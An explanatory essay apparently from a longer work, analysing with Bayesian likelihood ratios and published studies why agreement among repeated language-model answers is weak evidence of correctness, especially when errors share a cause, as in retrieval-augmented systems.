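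Bayes's theorem makes the argument precise. It uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 60% chance is odds of 1.5. Start with the odds that one answer is right, then learn that a second answer agrees with it:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

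The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the agreement is as evidence. If a second answer is as likely to match a wrong first answer as a right one, the ratio is 1 and their agreement is no evidence that the first answer is correct.

Suppose a system answers questions about dose limits, and each answer has a 60% chance of being right. The other 40% is spread evenly over ten wrong doses, at 4% each. Suppose also that errors are independent, so these chances are the same for the second answer whatever the first one was. A second answer then agrees with a right answer 60% of the time and with a wrong one 4% of the time. This likelihood ratio of 15 means that agreement raises the odds that the answer is right from 1.5 to 22.5, or a 96% chance. A third matching answer multiplies the odds by 15 again, which raises the chance to 99.7%.

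The argument can work even if most answers are wrong. If each answer has a 30% chance of being right and the other 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong doses, two matching answers are right 65% of the time and three are right 89% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, uses the same 30% figure to explain that a majority vote can succeed when the model is usually wrong, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. If one wrong dose came up 40% of the time and the right dose 30%, a larger vote would be more likely to pick the wrong dose.

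### Errors that share a cause

The next example keeps the 60% accuracy and changes only the source of the errors. Out of 1,000 questions, 250 are affected on every attempt by a fault such as a misprinted document or a wrong figure the model learned in training. For each of these questions, every answer gives the same wrong dose. On the other 750, each answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the errors scatter over ten wrong doses as before.

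If the system answers every question twice, about 480 pairs agree on the right dose. Another 3 agree on a wrong dose by chance, and all 250 pairs with a shared fault agree on a wrong dose. So only 65% of the 733 agreeing pairs are right. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 15 to about 1.3.

| Number of answers, all in agreement | Chance of being right, independent errors | Chance of being right, shared fault in a quarter of questions |
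|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 96% | 65% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 61% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 50% |

In the last column, five matching answers are worse evidence of correctness than a single answer. Requiring all five to match excludes many questions on which the system is usually right but errs once, and it keeps every question with a shared fault. A majority vote would tolerate the occasional error, but it could be right on at most 750 of the 1,000 questions.

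Repeated samples from a language model are independent in the sense that one draw does not influence the next, but they all come from the same model and the same prompt. If the model's most probable answer to a question is wrong, more samples will only make it clearer which answer is most probable.

### From majority voting to semantic entropy

When Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022, they reasoned that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs. In one of their examples, a model must find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. One sampled solution subtracted 20 and 15 from 60. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both got 25 miles, while the model's default solution left out the last 15 miles and got 40.

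On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, majority voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain was smaller on the factual questions of HotpotQA, which the model answered without documents, where exact match rose from 28.9% to 33.8%. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples giving the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain. This is a weaker claim than saying high agreement is a sign that the model is right. The assumption that wrong solutions tend to reach different answers was a hypothesis in 2022, and a later textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), still calls it an intuition.

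Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, extended the idea to whole passages. They expected repeated versions of a passage to agree on facts the model had learned and differ on details it had made up. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each. For every sentence in the original passages, a second model classified whether each of the 20 versions supported it. They also labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in 73% of them. Sentences supported by fewer versions were more likely to be false.

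The main measure Manakul and colleagues used, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average share of selected sentences that belong to the target class. The method scored 93.4 out of 100 at finding false sentences, against 73.0 for random selection. At finding true sentences, it scored 67.1 against 27.0. Certifying answers depends on this second score, which was much lower partly because true sentences were rare. When they replaced the 20 versions with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article, the first score hardly changed (93.6) but the second rose to 73.1, so checking against an outside source helped most with confirming true sentences.

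Semantic entropy measures how much a set of answers varies in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) developed it further.

1. The model answers the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. The *Nature* study used ten answers.
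2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France.
3. Each group $c$ gets a probability $p(c)$, the sum of the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in it. Semantic entropy is then

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c) \ln p(c).$$

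Semantic entropy is 0 when all the answers have the same meaning, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, the answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two form one group with a probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Entropy computed on the exact wording would be 0.94 in both cases.

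Some commercial models don't provide their probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that uses the share of answers in each group instead. It performed about as well. If seven of ten answers about zelphane give 20 mg, two give 40 mg and one gives 10 mg, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten give 40 mg, the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten were right.

The *Nature* study tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. The average AUROC was 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy based on wording. A right answer therefore had lower semantic entropy than a wrong one in about four comparisons out of five. Some mistakes came from the grouping. In one case, the second model put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, so a harmless difference in detail looked like uncertainty.

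Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. They exclude errors a model makes consistently because it learned a misconception or reasons badly in a systematic way, and they state that their method "does not guarantee factuality". They still think confabulations are a main source of error, because semantic entropy detected errors better than a method that can also catch consistent ones.

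That conclusion may not hold for RAG. The researchers gave the models no documents, because with documents the models made too few errors to study. Documents fill gaps in a model's knowledge, and those gaps are a likely cause of arbitrary answers. The errors that remain in a RAG system may therefore be more likely to share a cause, though the *Nature* study did not test this.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* is more optimistic, treating low semantic entropy as a sign that an answer is more trustworthy and calling the method "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". It also recommends several layers of safeguards, including RAG. A gate that relied on entropy alone would pass the ten answers of 40 mg. The *Nature* study measured how well entropy ranks answers to test questions, including some from the life sciences, but did not try the method in a clinic.

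### Testing the consistency hypothesis

All these methods assume that right answers resemble other answers more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested this assumption directly. They divided it into three statements about the answers to a single question:

- Sim-Correct: a right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is.
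- Sim-Separate: right answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
- Sim-Any: a right answer is more similar to all the other answers, whether right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

Sim-Separate is closest to the argument that errors scatter. Only Sim-Any is useful in practice, because it compares an answer with all the others, which a system can do without knowing which are right.

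The tests covered eight datasets: three for question answering, two for summarising news articles and three for turning questions into SQL database queries. The models produced 30 outputs for each input, five at each of six temperatures. All three statements held on average in every dataset, though less strongly for summaries, probably because good summaries of the same article can differ widely. The researchers also used an answer's average similarity to the others as a confidence score. On two question-answering datasets and one SQL dataset, this score had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.85, depending on the dataset and the type of average.

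The evidence from question answering and summaries is partly circular. The researchers counted an output as right if it shared enough words with a reference answer, and they measured similarity between outputs mainly by shared words too. Two outputs that overlap with the reference will tend to overlap with each other. The hypothesis also held for SQL, where this problem doesn't arise because a query counted as right only if it returned the correct data.

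A good AUROC can still leave a user with mostly wrong answers. On Spider, one of the SQL datasets, the best version of the score had an AUROC of 0.76, but only 21% of the outputs were correct. Rejecting the least confident outputs first raised accuracy on the rest to 35%, averaged over all possible cut-offs.

The link was also clearer for groups of questions than for single ones. Xiao and colleagues divided questions from Natural Questions into random groups and tested Sim-Any in each. Groups had to contain at least five or six questions on average, with 30 answers to each question, for 60% of them to show a statistically significant effect. The link may still exist for individual questions, since smaller groups provide less data to detect it. Because the groups were random, the test could not show whether the link is weaker for hard questions.

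In the SQL experiments, Xiao and colleagues also compared a general coding model with one given extra training on Spider. On two of the three datasets, the hypothesis held less strongly for the model with extra training. They suggest that this training may make wrong outputs less varied, although the two models also differed in other ways. If they are right, training a model for consistency also makes it repeat its wrong answers more often, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Developers therefore can't assume that agreement is as good a sign of accuracy after consistency training as it was before.

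### Agents that search for evidence

The experiment that most resembles a RAG system is in Mehta's (2026) *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*. Four language models, acting as agents, each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. They had tools to search for document titles, fetch a document's text and submit an answer. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the evidence. A question counted as consistent for a model if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and as inconsistent if they followed four or more.

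| Model | Accuracy on consistent questions (%) | Accuracy on inconsistent questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9 | 53.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3 | 64.7 |

These gaps are large, but they concern agreement in how the agents searched. Mehta also tested a rule that accepts an answer only if all three runs give it. The paper does not report the likelihood ratio in Bayes's formula, but readers can calculate it from the published accuracy and the share of questions accepted.

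| Model | Accuracy, single run (%) | Accuracy when three runs agree (%) | Share of right answers with full agreement (%) | Share of wrong answers with full agreement (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 87.2 | 64 | 26 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 88.1 | 61 | 32 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 87.8 | 67 | 41 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 73.4 | 66 | 62 | 1.1 |

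In the invented example with independent errors, three matching answers had a likelihood ratio of 15 × 15, or 225. Here the highest ratio is 2.4. Gemini's answers agreed fully almost as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so their agreement was very weak evidence of correctness, even though Gemini had the largest gap in the first table. The scoring wrongly rejected some right answers because of small differences in wording. Correcting this would probably raise the ratios, but it seems unlikely to bring them anywhere near 225.

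If errors often repeat, majority voting should help little, and with three runs it raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. Mehta contrasts this with gains of 5 to 17 points from voting in single-step reasoning, and argues that an early wrong search commits an agent to the wrong path. That would produce the same wrong answer every time only if the runs tend to make the same wrong search. The type of question may also matter. Wang and colleagues found that voting over 40 samples, without agents, added less than five points on HotpotQA. In Mehta's experiment with ten runs, voting added 4.4 points for Llama.

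### Hard questions

Agreement can correlate with accuracy across a test set simply because both are more common on easy questions. Suppose a system gets 90% of 100 easy questions right and is consistent on 90% of them. On 100 hard questions, it gets 20% right and is consistent on 30%. Suppose also that within each group, consistency is unrelated to accuracy. The system is then consistent on 120 questions and right on 87 of those, or 73%. It is inconsistent on 80 and right on 23 of those, or 29%. The gap is 44 points, but once a question is known to be hard, a consistent answer is no more likely to be right than an inconsistent one.

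Mehta checked for this by sorting the questions by the four models' average accuracy. Average accuracy was at least 80% on each of the 132 easy questions, below 40% on each of the 36 hard ones, and in between on the other 32. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on consistent questions than on inconsistent ones.

| Difficulty | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
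|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +11.2 | +6.8 | −0.5 | +16.5 |
| Medium | +6.7 | +15.0 | +6.4 | +34.3 |
| Hard | −5.6 | +8.9 | −5.8 | −4.2 |
| Hard, more lenient scoring | +8.9 | +16.1 | +9.7 | +11.5 |

Most of these gaps are much smaller than the overall ones, and the paper concludes that difficulty is the main confounder. After statistical adjustment for difficulty, the link remained moderately strong for Gemini, weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and absent for Claude. Claude was consistent and right on more than two-thirds of all questions, which left little variation to measure.

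On the hard questions, models were consistent in 61 cases, and the scoring counted 52 of them as wrong. An annotator judged about 30% of the 52 to be right answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Counting those as right raises the number of correct cases from 9 of the 61 (15%) to about 25 (41%). Both percentages are far below the 82 to 87% for consistent questions as a whole.

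Accuracy on these questions is low partly because Mehta defined hard questions by their low accuracy. Comparing consistent with inconsistent hard questions is more informative, but the direction of the difference depends on the scoring. Under the original scoring, three of the four models were less accurate when they were consistent. All four were more accurate when they were consistent under the more lenient scoring, which accepts an answer that shares enough words with the gold answer. Some of these figures are based on as few as nine questions, so the experiment can't settle whether agreement is useful evidence on hard questions. Majority voting changed accuracy on hard questions by between −1.4 and +0.9 points.

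A correlation across a whole test set therefore doesn't show that agreement is informative on hard questions. The figure of 82 to 87% also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, and two-thirds of Mehta's were easy. A hospital pharmacist who knows the common doses by heart may consult a system only about rare drugs and unusual combinations, where the share of hard questions could be much higher. The hospital could not use Mehta's method to identify the hard ones, because the method requires the correct answers.

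## The case that consistency alone cannot certify an answer

A hospital that can't tell which questions are hard might still use a consistency gate, which passes an answer to staff only if its consistency score reaches a threshold. The answers that pass form the certified set. People who rely on these answers need to know what share of them is wrong, which AUROC doesn't measure. A consistent error, meaning the same wrong answer every time, will pass any gate based only on agreement. The case against certifying answers by consistency alone therefore depends on how common such errors are.

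### How many errors pass the gate

Zhang and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard counted them in finance. They took 200 questions from each of four sets. Three sets were multiple-choice: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam and the Chartered Market Technician exam. The fourth, FinQA, requires the model to find or calculate a number from financial tables.

Each question was altered in up to ten ways, with three variants for each kind of change. Some variants paraphrased the question, translated it or put the options in a different order. Others added true background or irrelevant text, and one kind reversed the question's meaning, which changed the correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered the originals and the variants. This produced 23,170 observations, each covering one question and one kind of change. With a threshold of 0.8,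 the results were as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified (score of 0.8 or more) | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Not certified | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The certified set contained 60% of all the errors, and about one certified answer in 17 was wrong.

The gate passed 92.5% of right answers and 60.2% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 1.5 (the likelihood ratio). A failure is much stronger evidence. It multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by about 5.3, because the gate stopped 39.8% of wrong answers and only 7.5% of right ones.

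The ratios differ because the gate passes nearly 90% of all answers, including 60.2% of wrong ones. Even if it passed every right answer, a pass would multiply the odds that an answer is right by only 1/0.602, or about 1.7. A pass is strong evidence only if few wrong answers are consistent. To match the ratio of 15 in the earlier example, which had independent errors, the gate would have to pass only about 6% of wrong answers.

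A ratio of 1.5 doesn't help much when a system is often wrong. If 40% of all answers were wrong and the ratio stayed the same, about 30% of the certified answers would still be wrong.

### Testing the figures

Zhang and colleagues report that consistent errors hardly become rarer as the threshold rises. They made up 7.2% of all observations at a threshold of 0.5, 5.2% at 0.8 and 5.05% at 1.0, and the curve was already flat at 0.6. The paper treats this as evidence that the problem doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, but much of it follows from the scoring formula. For multiple-choice questions, the score is

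$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln n},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answers and $n$ is the number of answers. With the original question and three variants, $n$ is 4 and only five scores are possible.

| How the four answers split | Score |
|---|---|
| All the same | 1.00 |
| Three and one | 0.59 |
| Two and two | 0.50 |
| Two, one and one | 0.25 |
| All different | 0.00 |

If one of the four answers differs, the score drops to 0.59, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1.0 requires all four to match, and the curve must be flat in that range. The paper correctly concludes that raising the threshold would not remove the errors. A stricter test would have needed more variants of each question, and the experiment doesn't show how many errors would remain with ten or twenty.

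The formula also conflicts with the paper's prominent claim that 77.7% of consistent errors were identical across all variants, since it implies 100% for multiple-choice questions. The appendix lists 942 consistent errors with identical answers, which is exactly the number of consistent errors in the three multiple-choice sets combined. The other 271 match the number from FinQA. The 77.7% therefore looks like the share of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice questions, although the paper does not state this. If so, it does not measure how persistent the errors are. This does not affect the main finding that about 60% of errors passed a test that, for most questions, required four identical answers.

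It is unclear how precise that 60% is, because the 23,170 observations come from only about 800 questions. Each question appears about 29 times on average, under different kinds of change and with different set-ups. If a model gets a question wrong once, it will probably get it wrong under other changes too. About 70 questions answered wrong all 29 times would be enough to produce all 2,014 errors. The paper's significance tests treat the observations as independent, so they greatly overstate certainty.

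Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the number of consistent errors, since a model that is consistently right looks consistently wrong if the key is wrong. If the key were wrong for 1% of the questions, that could account for about 200 of the 1,213 consistent errors. Zhang and colleagues chose professional exams because they expected the keys to be reliable, but they don't report an independent check of the keys.

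The share of errors that were consistent also varied between question sets, from 48% on the easier CFA exam to 83% on FinQA, although the overall error rates on these two sets were similar, at about 8% and 9%. FinQA is the closest of the four sets to RAG because the model has to draw its answer from supplied material. Its high share may mean that models misread a table the same way each time, but part of the difference could come from how the paper scored free-form answers.

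### Errors that survive fifteen samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples for each question and compared them with the model's default answer. They counted a wrong default answer as a consistent error only if all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose. As models improve, consistent errors can therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

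Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could detect the errors. With Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting inconsistent errors and 0.46 for consistent ones, which is slightly worse than chance.

The second figure follows almost directly from the definition. These errors were selected because their samples were unanimous, so their semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible score. A right answer can tie with that score but can't beat it. AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so it can't exceed 0.5 here for semantic entropy or any other measure of agreement. It would be 0.46 if 92% of right answers were also unanimous. The more informative result is that all four types of detection method in the study struggled with these errors.

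The models in that study are now old, but newer experiments suggest the same conclusion. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. The model is otherwise the same in both modes, so comparing them isolates the effect of reasoning. Althoubi drew eight samples per question and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME and AMC, which contain mathematics problems with open answers, and from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice with four and ten options respectively.

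| Question set | 8B model, reasoning off → on (%) | 32B model, reasoning off → on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38 → 51 | 30 → 49 |
| AIME | 14 → 26 | 10 → 19 |
| AMC | 22 → 25 | 16 → 59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65 → 77 | 61 → 74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 60 → 75 | 59 → 77 |

Wrong answers to the same question matched each other more often with reasoning than without it in all ten comparisons. On GPQA-Diamond, choosing randomly among the three wrong options would produce a match only a third of the time. Because reasoning might leave errors on a different, harder set of questions, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The match rate still rose with reasoning in all nine comparisons with enough data.

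Agreement remained a good signal overall, despite the paper's title. Its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.94 with reasoning on and between 0.87 and 0.96 with it off. Reasoning reduced the share of questions on which most samples were wrong from 37% to 14%, but the remaining errors were more likely to repeat across samples.

Samples can often agree on a wrong answer even when they are drawn independently. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives each possible answer to a question, then simulates independent samples with those frequencies. For five recent open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on questions where the majority answer was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93% on GPQA-Diamond and 59 to 78% on AIME. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a model's stable preference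 for one wrong answer to a given question.

### The most consistent model can be among the least accurate

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) suggests that it is risky for a buyer to use consistency to choose between models rather than between answers. The audit uses 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three versions of GPT-4.1, asking each question 50 times. Ding compared the majority answer with the correct one.

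On GPQA-Diamond, the full GPT-4.1 was the most consistent version, with at least 80% of its samples agreeing in 77% of cases. The majority answer was still wrong in 48% of those cases, hardly better than the 52% error rate for all its answers. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate on the same questions. Its majority answer was wrong 36% of the time when at least 80% of samples agreed, compared with an error rate of 48% overall.

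The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which release of each model they used. Ding reran 48 of the questions with fixed releases, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate. The rerun was too small to confirm that agreement among GPT-4.1's answers was also a weaker sign of correctness.

Part of the agreement depended on the order of the options. In a separate test, also with 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled the options. The model kept the same majority answer in every order on only 35% of the questions. Fifty samples of one prompt can't reveal this problem because the options stay in the same order. Changing the prompt is therefore a stronger test than repeating it, although Zhang and colleagues found that many errors persist through such changes too.

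Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested models that a clinic could run on an ordinary computer. Five models answered 200 questions from each of three medical question sets, with each question asked in five prompt styles, including plain language and an instruction to respond as a physician. Google's Gemma 2 had the highest average consistency on every set (0.85 to 0.89) but answered only 33 to 44% of questions correctly. Llama 3.2, which was less consistent (0.77 to 0.81), answered 49 to 65% correctly.

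Gemma 2, which the abstract describes as having the lowest accuracy, ranked last only among the four models trained to follow instructions. The fifth model, Meditron, lacked that training and scored lower, partly because it often failed to give a usable answer. On MedQA, which contains questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemma's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the other three instruction-trained models.

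On MedQA, Gemma 2 gave the same answer in all five styles on 50 of the 80 questions it got right (62.5%) and 77 of the 120 it got wrong (64%), so unanimity gave a user almost no indication of whether an answer was correct. Gemma 2 is a small, old model, and this result may not carry over to current ones.

The next table compares the likelihood ratios of gates from these studies. The studies do not report these ratios, but they can be calculated from the published error rates. For Ding's data, answers with at least 80% agreement count as certified.

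| Study, model and questions | Error rate, all answers (%) | Error rate, certified answers (%) | Likelihood ratio for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, GPT-4.1-mini with written reasoning, GPQA | 42 | 28 | 1.9 |
| Ding, GPT-4.1-mini, GPQA | 48 | 36 | 1.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 8.7 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Ding, GPT-4.1, GPQA | 52 | 48 | 1.2 |
| Hariprasad, Gemma 2, MedQA | 60 | 61 | 1.0 |

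The gates use different numbers of answers, so small differences between rows mean little, but all the ratios are low. Mehta's agents, which searched for their evidence, had ratios between 1.1 and 2.4 when three runs agreed.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a link between consistency and medical mistakes, though they measured a different kind of consistency. They asked a model to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, then asked the same model whether its output had that property. They counted the model as consistent if it answered yes. They compared ten models' consistency scores with how often each model repeated mistakes from a physician-checked collection.

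The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjustment for their accuracy on MedQA. In the fitted statistical model, an increase in consistency from 0.4 to 0.8 is associated with about 1.6 times the odds of repeating a mistake. Within a single language model, however, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The result is therefore a reason for caution when using consistency to choose between models, but it can't be used to identify which answers to distrust.

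Ten models are also a small sample, and much of the link came from one test, in which a model wrote a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judged it. A model that tends to approve whatever it sees could score as consistent and also overlook missing safety advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate this tendency from consistency.

### Whether a second model helps

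If one model keeps repeating an error, a different model might not. Tan and colleagues reported an overlap of only 9.6% between the consistent errors of one pair of models. They built a detector, called a cross-model probe, that combines evidence from the internal activity of the answering model and a second model. The probe detected consistent errors considerably better than existing methods in three model families. It needs access to the second model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to their models usually do not provide.

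Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic. They calculate that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would share about 45 errors across their 4,264 common observations if the models erred independently. They compare this with 159 shared consistent errors, about 3.5 times as many.

The expected 45 appears to include all shared errors, while the 159 includes only consistent ones. An expected 45 out of 4,264 is about 1%, which is what two models with error rates of about 10% would produce by chance. The paper also reports 282 shared errors in total, more than six times the expected number. Some of that excess would arise because the same questions are hard for both models.

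Even so, the paper's conclusion that a second model does not detect these failures is too strong. If the two models had similar error rates, each made roughly 440 errors, and the other model was also wrong on about 65% of them. The other model was right on the other 35% or so, and comparing the two answers would have exposed those errors. Comparing answers would also have exposed any cases where both models were wrong but gave different answers.

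The choice of models seems to explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. Across four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, the share ranged from 2% to 47%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to agree on errors if they had the same developer or architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, so checking an answer with a second model may become less useful as models improve.

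Ding's audit includes a small test of whether models from different companies make the same errors. On 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong 14 times and chose the same wrong option in 10 of those cases (71%, compared with 38% expected by chance). GPT-4.1 also chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 in 10 of their 15 shared errors, and as Claude Opus 4.7 in 6 of 12. All four models were wrong on six questions, though Ding suspects that some GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer key.

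Checking against a second model still seems to have worked better here than asking the same model again. GPT-4.1 gave the same majority answer as a Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions, depending on the Claude model, and between 6 and 10 of those shared answers were wrong. The error rate was therefore somewhere between 21% and 45% when the two models agreed, compared with 48% when GPT-4.1 agreed with itself. The sample is very small, and Ding does not make this comparison.

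When a system uses several models, it matters whether they vote on an answer or only flag possible errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper concludes that consensus is not a way to make answers more reliable.

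The same data are more encouraging for certification. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a rule that required all 15 to agree could have certified a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of them. But the rule might also have rejected many right answers, and running 15 models is expensive.

Adding models doesn't help much if they all err in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging such estimates would leave most of the shared error in place.

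In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh and colleagues tested disagreement between models as a sign of error in long answers, using five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared how similar a model's answers were to each other with how similar they were to other models' answers. When a model's own answers agreed, they were more likely to be wrong if they differed more from the other models' answers. Adding this measure to self-agreement made it easier to decide which answers to withhold. This gives some support to Tan and colleagues' view that a second model can reveal errors that the first one repeats.

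### What filtering still achieves

A defender of consistency gates can reply that an imperfect gate can still be useful. In the finance experiment, the gate reduced the error rate by a third without anyone supplying a correct answer. Out of every 1,000 answers, 87 were wrong. The gate would pass 897 answers, including 52 errors, and hold back 103, including 35 errors. A person who checked the held-back answers would find a mistake in about one in three, compared with one in eleven or twelve if they checked answers at random.

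Zhang and colleagues accept that consistency is informative, but they object to treating answers that pass the consistency gate as if someone had verified them. The gate also has a drawback, because about two-thirds of the answers it holds back are right. Whether holding answers back is worthwhile depends on what happens to them next. A held-back answer about a drug dose, for example, is useful only if a pharmacist is available to check it.

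Agreement can also save computing time. Ding simulated a rule that stops drawing samples once enough of them agree. The rule used 60% fewer samples on average than drawing all 50, with the same error rate. This works even if agreement is weak evidence of correctness, because further samples would rarely have changed the majority answer.

Nearly all these experiments tested models without live retrieval. FinQA supplies its financial tables and PubMedQA, one of Hariprasad's three medical sets, supplies a research abstract, but the model receives the same material however the question is worded. Only Mehta's agents searched for documents, and only within ten paragraphs. In an ordinary RAG system, rewording the question can retrieve a different document that corrects the error, or the same faulty one again.

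## What agreement shows when answers share the same documents

Whether rewording corrects an error depends on how much the retrieved documents change from one attempt to the next. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* writes the probability of an answer $r$ to a question $q$ as a sum over the sets of documents $c$ that the retriever might return:

$$p(r \mid q) = \sum_{c} p(r \mid q, c)\, p(c \mid q).$$

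Each term multiplies the chance of fetching a set of documents by the chance of getting the answer $r$ from it. If the retriever nearly always returns the same set, the term for that set largely determines the probability of $r$. Suppose it returns a set $c^\star$ 95% of the time. The probability of any answer can then differ by at most 5 percentage points from what it would be if the retriever returned $c^\star$ every time. More samples give a more precise estimate of how the generator answers from $c^\star$, but almost no evidence about whether $c^\star$ is right.

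Suppose a hospital's document store contains two dosing tables for zelphane. The old table limits adults with "kidney disease" to 40 mg a day. The current one gives a limit of 20 mg but uses the term "renal impairment", so a retriever that favours matching words returns the old table for a question about kidney disease. A pharmacist asks that question in ten wordings, and all ten retrieve the old table. If the generator copies the figure correctly 98% of the time, there is an 82% chance ($0.98^{10}$) that all ten answers are 40 mg.

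If all ten wordings had fetched the current table, the chance of ten matching correct answers would also be 82%. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the agreement shows only that the generator copies reliably and is no evidence about which table the system used. The pharmacist would learn more if the wordings fetched different tables. If seven fetched the old table, three fetched the current one and the generator made no copying errors, only 24 of the 45 pairs of answers (53%) would agree, and a gate with a threshold of 0.8 would stop the answer.

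### Four causes of a shared error

Repeated answers from a RAG system can share an error for several reasons:

- The source is outdated, as in the example.
- The source is missing. The store doesn't contain the answer or the retriever doesn't find it, and the model answers from memory.
- Several sources repeat one error. Five leaflets may have copied the same misprint, so they look like five pieces of evidence but count as one.
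- The source is right, but the generator misreads it the same way each time, for example by taking the dose from the row for healthy adults.

Faithfulness scores reliably target only misreadings, because these are the only cases where the answer conflicts with the retrieved text. They may also flag an answer whose source is missing, if the scorer requires support for every claim.

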